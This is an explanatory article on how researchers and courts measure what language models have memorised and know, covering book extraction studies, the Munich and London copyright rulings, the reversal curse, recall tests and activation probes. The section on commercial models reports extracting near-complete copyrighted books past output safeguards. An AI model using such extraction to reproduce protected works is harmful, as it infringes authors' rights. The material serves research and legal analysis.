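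The test resembles the charging rule from compression theory, but token counts measure information only roughly. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each freely chosen token can carry about 17 bits, so a 10-token prompt can carry about 170 bits, more than the 150 needed for the 50-word passage. A prompt found by search could therefore, in principle, specify the whole passage and still pass the test, though it may not be possible to steer a real model that precisely. A short prompt in plain English is better evidence, because there are far fewer such prompts to choose from.

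The test can also be too strict. It doesn't count 50 tokens of a novel as memorized if the model needs the previous 200 to recite them, even if no model could do that without training on the novel. It also can't detect a memorized fact as short as "Turku", because no useful prompt is shorter than one token. It works best for long texts, where a short prompt can't contain the content.

### Two hundred books

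Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to see how much of each of 200 books each model had memorised. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that is known to be in the training data of several of the models, including Meta's Llama series. The researchers drew half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works connected with authors who were suing Meta.

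For each book, they moved a 100-token window from beginning to end in steps of ten characters, and at each step computed the probability of the window's second half (the suffix) given its first half. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, the 10-bit case above, which corresponds to an average of about 87 per cent per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

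Coverage of most books was very low in most of the models. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights and memorised more than any other model in the study, coverage of most books was below 2 per cent. The researchers could extract from it about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3. But the same model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 per cent.

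Raising the required probability shows how reliably the text comes out. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Cooper and colleagues compared its coverage with that of *Harry Potter*:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
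| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't determine whether a model memorises it. Size partly explains the differences, since larger models usually memorise more. But Llama 3.1 70B covers 49.1 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, cover 3.9 and 5.8 per cent. Within the Llama series, newer models usually memorise more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Repetition probably matters too, because people often quote and copy popular books online, and removing duplicates from training data is known to reduce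 memorisation.

Someone without the book might not be able to extract it even when coverage is high, because supplying every 50-token prefix requires already having at least half the text. So Cooper and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 70B produce *Harry Potter* in one continuous run. They started it with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using beam search, a deterministic decoding method that follows several likely continuations at once. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter number whenever it did.

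The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and italics. The researchers supplied only a few opening words, the chapter numbers and a handful of settings, which contain far less information than the roughly one million bits in a compressed novel. This is about as strong as evidence from extraction gets. The researchers stress that it is an extreme case, and most of the other books they tested gave very different results.

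### Why a rate can be too high

A verbatim continuation is evidence of memorisation only if the model couldn't have predicted it without training on the text. To check this, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the cut-off for Llama 3.1's training data. They tested about 62,000 passages from one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most predictable passage had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, or roughly 53 bits, which is far from the 10-bit threshold. Longer prefixes of up to 800 tokens didn't change this, so a long prefix alone does not make an unseen suffix predictable.

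The copyright notice is the exception. Publishers use nearly the same wording in thousands of books, so a model can reproduce the notice in a book it has never seen. The researchers found other such passages with Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could continue four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had almost certainly memorised those words from other sources, so while this is good evidence that its weights hold the quotations, it is no evidence that the model trained on Coates's book.

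A model can reproduce some passages without having memorised them. One that can count will continue a numbered list, and one that has learned the usual form of a contract may guess a standard clause. An extraction rate is therefore weak evidence of memorisation if the rate is about as high on comparable text the model has never seen, as it was with Morris and colleagues' largest training sets. Cooper and colleagues note that early studies of copyrighted text often lacked this comparison, which makes those studies' results hard to interpret.

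### Why a rate is usually too low

An extraction rate that excludes guessable passages is a lower bound on what the weights hold. The threshold alone leaves out a great deal. A passage that the model produces once in a million attempts takes 20 bits to encode, compared with 150 for unfamiliar text. The weights have supplied about 130 bits, but the passage doesn't count as extracted. Cooper and colleagues think they could have set the threshold lower, given how improbable the unseen passages were, but they preferred missing some memorised text to counting text that the model hadn't memorised.

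The length of the suffix also matters, so extraction rates measured with different lengths are not comparable. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token suffix has a probability of about 0.5 per cent and counts as extracted. A 100-token suffix has a probability of 0.003 per cent and doesn't count, although the model predicts each token equally well.

Prompt length can make an even larger difference. Prefixes of 50 tokens extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while prefixes of 800 tokens extract nearly 80 per cent. The weights are the same in both tests, so a tester who used only the shorter prefixes would have missed most of what the model had memorised. Some other books stayed largely unextractable at every prefix length, and it is unclear whether the model had stored little of them or needed some other kind of prompt.

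Extraction also misses training text that a model never writes out, so a rate of zero shows only that the method found none. The missed text includes passages that some of Morris and colleagues' models could distinguish from new ones but not reproduce, and text that refusal training stops a model from outputting.

### Commercial models

Most commercial models have private weights and safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, so researchers can usually study only their output. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four such models from 2025 and counted long passages in their output that matched the original books almost word for word.

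The researchers obtained large portions of copyrighted material from all four, but the amount depended heavily on the model, the book and the settings. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the entire text of four books, two of them still in copyright. In its best run, it reproduced 95.8 per cent of one book nearly verbatim. But most experiments on the eleven in-copyright books recovered no more than 10 per cent. As with open-weight models, the researchers recovered a few books almost whole and much less of most others.

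The results can't be used to rank the four models by how much they have memorised, and the researchers don't use them that way. A low figure may mean that the safeguards worked, the settings were wrong or the model memorised little. A high figure is easier to interpret, because safeguards can't make a model reproduce a book it hasn't memorised.

### Reconstruction from the weights alone

To extract text by prompting, a tester needs at least a short piece of the text or needs to know what to ask for. A tester may also be able to reconstruct text from the weights without running the model on any prompt.

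The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each pixel of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights start at zero, each training step adds a multiple of a training picture to them. After training on a single picture, the weights are a brighter, darker or negative version of that picture, and anyone can display them as an image. Training on a thousand pictures blends them together in the weights, and there is usually no way to separate them without knowing more about the pictures.

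Networks with several layers don't simply add pictures up. But for some simple networks that sort inputs into two classes, a related equation approximately holds if training continues long after the network classifies every example correctly:

$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights (up to an overall scale), $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its class ($+1$ or $-1$), and $f$ is the network's output. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how the output would change if each weight changed slightly, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the example contributes. Someone who has the weights can search for examples that make the two sides of the equation match. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) used this method to recover recognisable training pictures from small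 image classifiers trained on a few hundred pictures.

This is strong evidence about those networks, because the method supplies little beyond the network's design and a general idea of what pictures look like. It can't recover examples that the network classifies by more than the minimum margin, because their $\lambda_i$ is zero and they drop out of the equation. Large language models are also far from meeting the method's assumptions. Their training normally stops well before they predict every passage correctly, and at a few bits per weight they couldn't store most of their training text. In court cases over books and song lyrics, the evidence comes from prompting the model.

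### The lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I decided a case between OpenAI and GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers. The case concerned nine song lyrics and two of the models behind ChatGPT (GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), records that the lyrics were in the training data.

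GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were or how its chorus went. They used custom versions of ChatGPT with web search switched off, so that it could not look up the answers. Some of those versions also had an instruction describing the chatbot as an expert who knew all song lyrics, but the instruction contained no lyrics itself. ChatGPT answered with altered versions of the lyrics.

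The court held that comparing a work with the output of a simple prompt can establish that the model has memorised the work. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges considered the lyrics too long and too complex to match by chance. Their reasoning is similar to the researchers', except that they relied on their own estimate of what could happen by chance instead of a test on unseen text. A song title and a request for the chorus supply very little of the chorus, so most of the text must have come from somewhere else.

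The court then held that the memorised lyrics were a reproduction under German law, which is based on an EU directive covering reproduction "by any means and in any form". Its reasons were that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model and that people could perceive them indirectly, by using it. It was enough that the lyrics were in the parameters, even if training had broken them up and nobody could point to a distinct set of data. The court also thought it irrelevant that the model stores only probabilities. GEMA had similarly argued that a trained model always returns the same probabilities for the same input, and that any randomness comes from a later step that OpenAI designed.

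OpenAI could not rely on the German exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for the automated analysis of texts. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover memorisation during training. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. A user who provokes an infringing answer may become responsible instead, but not one who simply asks for the words of a song. Cooper and colleagues suggest a similar scale for American law, with a stronger case against the developer when simple prompts are enough and a weaker one when a user needs hundreds or thousands of attempts. The strength of the case would then depend on how strongly the model is disposed to produce the text.

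### The photographs in London

A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had given judgment in the High Court in London on Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had already dropped much of its original case. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also dropped its claim about the images Stable Diffusion generated, after Stability AI blocked the prompts concerned.

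Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 can make it unlawful to import, possess or deal in an article that is an infringing copy of a work. Getty argued that the Stable Diffusion weights were such an article because making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright. According to the law firm William Fry, Getty did not claim that the model stored any of its photographs.

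Smith accepted much of Getty's case, including that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that she also treated downloading the weights in the United Kingdom as importing them, and found evidence that the training data had included Getty's pictures. The claim failed because the weights had to be a copy of the photographs to be an infringing copy, and she decided they were not. In the passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, she found that the weights do not store the photographs and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

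### How far the two courts disagree

The Freelance writes that the Munich court's later ruling against the music generator Suno directly contradicted the Getty judgment. The general statements in the two rulings do conflict, but the courts had very different evidence. The Munich judges had nine lyrics that were established to be in the training data, and answers to compare with the originals. In London, Getty had withdrawn its claim about generated images and did not argue that the weights held copies, so the Munich judges would have had nothing to compare under their own test if they had received that case.

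The statutes explain less of the difference between the two rulings. Under them, Getty had to argue about importing an article, while GEMA could complain directly about reproduction. But both courts accepted that the law could in principle cover a file of numbers. The decisive point in London was whether the weights stored the photographs, which is mostly a question of fact about a particular model and particular pictures.

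A disagreement remains about the reasoning. Smith's description of the weights as the product of learned patterns wouldn't settle a case with better evidence of extraction. That description is also true of the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, which can regenerate almost all of *Harry Potter*. The Munich reasoning fits that model better. But it doesn't support the broader claim that a model contains a copy of everything it trained on, since the same weights yield almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. Memorisation therefore has to be shown separately for each author's book, which is why Cooper and colleagues think class actions are a poor way to bring claims about it.

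Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists GEMA's case against OpenAI as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Suno ruling of 31 July 2026, which concerned six songs, was not yet final when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported it. In England, Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Neither the OpenAI appeal nor the Getty appeal appears to have been decided by early December 2026.

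The EU's Court of Justice may affect the German cases before then. The Munich judges mentioned a pending Hungarian case about Google's chatbot, which is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. McDermott (2026) reports in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, published an opinion on the case in November 2026. The opinion suggests that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A court could hold a company liable for a model's answers without deciding whether the weights are a copy.

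## Facts a model gives to one question and not to another

In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized telephone books sorted by number instead of by name. The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) point out in *Fragmentation and information access* that such a book contains the same listings as an ordinary one. However, a hacker who had only a number could find its owner at once in the reversed book, but would have had to read hundreds of pages of the ordinary one.

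Human memory can work the same way. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, who has a neighbour named Beatrice Ogden in flat 23-H. When someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he insists that he knows and can't produce the name. Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, even though they have long known the word "dreamt" and how to spell it.

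It is therefore not enough to list the information Jack has. Elga and Rayo propose an access table, which lists what information is available under each condition of asking:

| Condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a name and asks for the flat | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Someone gives a flat and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

Each row works like a separate conditional about what Jack would say if asked. Rows can contradict each other. One of Elga and Rayo's examples is a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), puts probabilities in the rows. A crossword solver looking at four blanks followed by M and T may give "dreamt" a low probability until somebody mentions the word, and then a high one. Language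 models compute probabilities for every prompt, so a tester can fill in as many rows of a model's table as time allows.

The difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the conditions. A table with a row for every question would list Jack's answers without explaining them, while a table with a single row would get some of them wrong. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture as many of a person's dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. They don't require the rows to match separate parts of the mind. For a model, "Where was Mira Holt born?" and "What is Mira Holt's birthplace?" can share a row if the answers nearly always agree.

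### The reversal curse

Many language models have a table like Jack's. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington directed a work called "A Journey Through Time". For one group of 30 people, the name always came before the description. For another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A further group of people appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be turned round. The researchers then asked new questions in both directions:

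| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name first | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

(The 50 per cent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.) Larger models, other training settings and a much bigger dataset made no difference. But models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

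When a person's name had come before their description in training and the model was asked which name fit the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data. Measured by code length, the weights therefore supplied no information about the name in answer to that question. But a tester with a list of the 30 names could ask the model to describe each person and look for the matching description. The list doesn't show which name belongs to which description, so if the search succeeds, the weights have supplied that information, which amounts to $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits.

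Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name them 79 per cent of the time. When they took the resulting 1,573 pairs of parent and child, named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded on only 33 per cent, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training text named each parent and child. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, so some failures could be refusals. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested the first Llama models, which had no such training, and found the same imbalance.

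Later work mostly attributes the reversal curse to the direction of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that next-word prediction runs in only one direction, so a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B from A but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the weights that would store the reverse association stay at zero after training in one direction.

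Changing the training helps models answer reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on these questions for GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, against 0 per cent for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to such questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that training on both orders largely removed the problem, and that the models had already learned what it means for one relation to be the inverse of another.

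A model trained in both directions may still store the fact as two separate records. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared the activations of models trained by filling in masked words. These models could answer in both directions, but their activations looked more like two separate records than one shared record. If the fact is stored twice, a model with only one of these records would be missing information.

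### Encoding and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) take a different view of reversed questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study of how models' answers vary with the way a question is asked. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. They asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI every question, with and without letting the model reason first, and collected eight answers each time. Another model graded the roughly 4.5 million answers.

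One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words just before Paterson's name. The model either continues the text or answers a question placed after it, and is not allowed to reason first. To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers leave out the article. They ask for the bassist in two differently worded questions, and in two others they give his name and ask for the band.

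Let $g(q)$ be the fraction of correct answers to question $q$, leaving out answers that the grader couldn't mark as right or wrong. If $E_f$ contains the two encoding tests for fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four plain questions, then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E_f, \qquad f \text{ is known if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

In Elga and Rayo's terms, one good row is enough for encoding, but knowledge requires all four. Elga and Rayo reject the one-row standard as an account of belief. They think we can credit someone with a belief when their table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it, which is a vaguer standard than requiring one good row or four.

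The best models of the time had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them (the paper gives both 25–33 and 26–34 per cent). These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
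| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Newer models have since surpassed all of these. Larger Gemma models had encoded far more facts, but the share of facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall rose from 13 to about 32 per cent.

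Models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its encoded facts when the question reversed the order of the article (74 per cent) than when it followed that order (82.9 per cent).

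The wording of a question made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. By Elga and Rayo's standard, these models' tables need separate rows for the two directions but not for the two wordings of each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparent cases of hidden knowledge, where a score computed from a model's activations outperforms its output, may also be facts that the model can recall in the right context.

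### Does the test measure encoding?

The gap between encoding and knowledge comes partly from how the two are defined. Suppose a model passes each of the six tests on 80 per cent of facts, independently of the others. It passes at least one of the two encoding tests on $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96 per cent, of the facts, but all four knowledge tests on only $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent. The model then appears not to know more than half of what it encoded, although it is equally good at every test. Real results are less extreme because a model that passes one test on a fact usually passes the others. Still, GPT-5 recalled only about 65 per cent of its encoded facts in both directions, noticeably less than in either direction alone.

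A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which ask for the same answer as the encoding tests. GPT-5 failed these questions for about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded. Training on a fact in only one direction can't explain those failures, because the model had already given the answer in that direction in the encoding test.

A model might infer some of these facts from the article without having stored them. The openings average about 100 words, and a capable model might work out or guess the missing name from the surrounding details. It would then fail the plain question, which lacks those details, and be wrongly counted as having stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding facts that were easy to guess and by not allowing the model to reason, but a model can combine several clues in a single pass without writing out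 any reasoning. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding tests on only 14 per cent of facts, so the articles don't make the answers obvious, though a stronger model may need fewer clues.

One could measure how much the article itself contributes by running the same tests on articles about events after a model's training ended, as Cooper and colleagues did with new books. Any success on those articles would have to come from inference or luck. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a related check with OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They wrote questions about later events and kept only those that three sizes of the model each got wrong in all 11 open-ended attempts. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the smallest model still picked the right answer about 33 per cent of the time and the largest about 44 per cent. Larger models may therefore be better at choosing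 a plausible answer when they have never learned the correct one.

This weakens Calderon and colleagues' main argument about the reversal curse. They found that the models' difficulty with reversed questions disappeared when each question came with four possible answers. In this format, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

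A model can still recognise the right option without the reverse association. Given the choice of Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, it can start from each band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson. Similarly, if someone gave Jack four names and asked which person lives in 23-H, he would easily get from "Beatrice Ogden" to the flat. With only four options, checking each one is quick.

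The multiple-choice results are therefore compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding of separate entries. If a model has only the forward entry, it fails the open reversed question because the reverse entry is missing, even though the fact as a whole counts as encoded. In the larger models, about 40 to 50 per cent of the failures were on reversed questions alone. The rest all included a failure on a direct question, so the case for recall problems doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved.

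### Does reasoning retrieve a fact or derive it?

When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without reasoning, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Reasoning without the article would probably not have helped this much if the encoding test had mainly picked up guesses the models made from the article. Reasoning also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

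Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make the model's answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. It might let the model derive the answer from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve a stored answer. Luck can't be the main reason in models trained to reason, because they became more consistently correct. In the Gemma models, which the researchers simply told to think step by step, correct answers turned up more often but less reliably, as we would expect if reasoning made the answers more varied.

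Derivation is harder to exclude. Calderon and colleagues give the example of where the band Oasis played its first concert. A model that hasn't stored the answer might remember that the band came from Manchester and that new bands often played at the Boardwalk, a well-known club there. It would then correctly guess the Boardwalk. The researchers favor retrieval as the explanation because their questions don't need several steps and because reasoning helped mostly with encoded facts. They acknowledge that a model missing one fact may also lack the related facts needed to derive it.

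In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question, with and without reasoning, and counted how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for every model and set of questions, in some cases nearly doubling it. Picking one correct answer out of 100 can supply up to 6.6 bits of information, but this can't explain the difference, because the researchers picked answers the same way with and without reasoning.

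The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The share of correct first answers rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. The filler contains no facts to reason from, but the model could still combine stored facts internally while processing it. Accuracy fell again when the filler was very long, and no length of filler matched real reasoning.

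Most of the remaining benefit came from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed statements that gave the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the improvement. This resembles a person remembering a name by thinking of where they last heard it, but the model could equally have inferred the answer from some of those facts. When the model recalled a related fact wrongly, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

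For an access table, the difference between retrieving a fact and deriving it doesn't matter. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers, who may care only that a book arrives quickly, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. Similarly, a safety tester often needs to know only whether the model can produce a fact, but the difference matters to somebody who wants to know whether the weights store Mira Holt's address. In both cases the model writes the reasoning text itself, so the tester has supplied almost nothing.

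Facts planted in the training data would give a cleaner test. Allen-Zhu and Li chose their invented people's employers at random, so no other fact implies them. If a model named the right employers more often than chance after reasoning, it would have to be retrieving them rather than inferring them.

Models may also store some facts that their current reasoning fails to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that, by default, they didn't reason in the most useful way when asked to recall facts. Telling them to think step by step helped, as did training that rewarded correct recall. In Calderon and colleagues' study, the best models failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent of facts even with reasoning, but better methods would probably lower that share.

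### Supplying the first token

People who have a name on the tip of their tongue can often say it once someone gives them the first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tried the equivalent on 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion weights. When a model answered a question wrongly, they started its answer with the first token of the correct one and let it continue. They left one-token answers out of their main results because the first token is then the whole answer.

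Giving the model the first token of the correct answer corrected between 20 and 50 per cent of the errors on English questions, and at least 40 per cent for all but the three weakest models. But the token also supplies information. For example, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P can guess Paris without knowing it. In nearly three-fifths of the errors made by the two Llama models that the researchers examined most closely, the correct first token wasn't among the tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the model's probability. It therefore had a probability of at most 5 per cent, so supplying it gave the model at least 4.3 bits of information.

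The improvement doesn't come merely from starting the answer, because starting it with a wrong token lowered accuracy. A random first token lowered it by an average of 22.7 percentage points. A plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two models tested. But these results don't show whether a model is recalling the answer or guessing, since a wrong first token would also mislead a model that was guessing.

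Sok and colleagues therefore designed a better control. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer, so each token was right for one question and wrong for the other. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the right and wrong tokens about equal probability beforehand. If the first token helped only by narrowing down the possible answers, the model should have continued from both tokens with equal confidence.

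The four models in this test changed their original answers about as often with either cue, but they continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. If a model always prefers the correct start when it has relevant information and otherwise picks at random, these rates imply that it has such information on between a fifth and a third of these questions. That information may be only part of the fact. For example, a model that had learned only that the 1900 Olympics were in France would also favour Paris over London. The control is good evidence that the weights often contribute something beyond the hint, but it can't show that they contribute the whole answer to a particular question.

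The models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights reasoned through each question 16 times. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 77 per cent of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. But the model rarely found the right start without the correct answer to guide it. When the researchers had it try 36 possible first characters, it usually remained more confident in its original wrong answer.

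### Declining to answer

All these tests work best when the model attempts an answer. Suppose two models are asked where Mira Holt was born. Both assign the same probabilities to the possible towns, with Turku highest at 0.40, but one has learned to decline whenever no answer reaches 0.50. That model replies that it doesn't know, while the other answers "Turku". Calderon and colleagues left such non-answers out of their scores, which is sensible when there are few of them. In their study, non-answers and answers at the wrong level of detail together made up less than 5 per cent.

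When a model answers "I don't know," a tester can't tell whether its best guess would have been right. If a model declined to say where Mira Holt was born, its refusal would be weak evidence that its weights lack her birthplace. The tester could then ask for its best guess, a question that gives the model no information about the town.

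## Reading answers from a model's internal states

If a model doesn't output a town's name even when asked to guess, a tester who has its weights can run it and examine the activations. Each layer produces thousands of numbers for every word, and people can't identify a birthplace by reading them, so testers usually use a probe.

### How a probe works

Suppose the tester has a list of people whose birthplaces are public. They run the model on a question about Jean Sibelius followed by the correct answer, Hämeenlinna, and record the activations $h$ that one layer produces at the end of the answer. They label this example "correct". They do the same with a wrong answer, such as Oulu, label it "wrong", and repeat the procedure for a few thousand other people. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

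$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the list of multipliers $u$ and the single number $b$ until the probe labels the examples well. The model's own weights stay fixed. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples. Some layers work much better than others, so researchers usually train one probe per layer and pick the best using a separate set of examples, which keeps the choice from inflating the final score. (A few methods, which come up later, look for truth in activations without any labels.)

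A probe can be highly accurate either because the activations already distinguish right answers from wrong ones or because the probe has learned to do so itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Such a probe could, for example, store people's birthplaces itself.

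### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to test the same probe on a task that the model can't have learned. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks selectivity.

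| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

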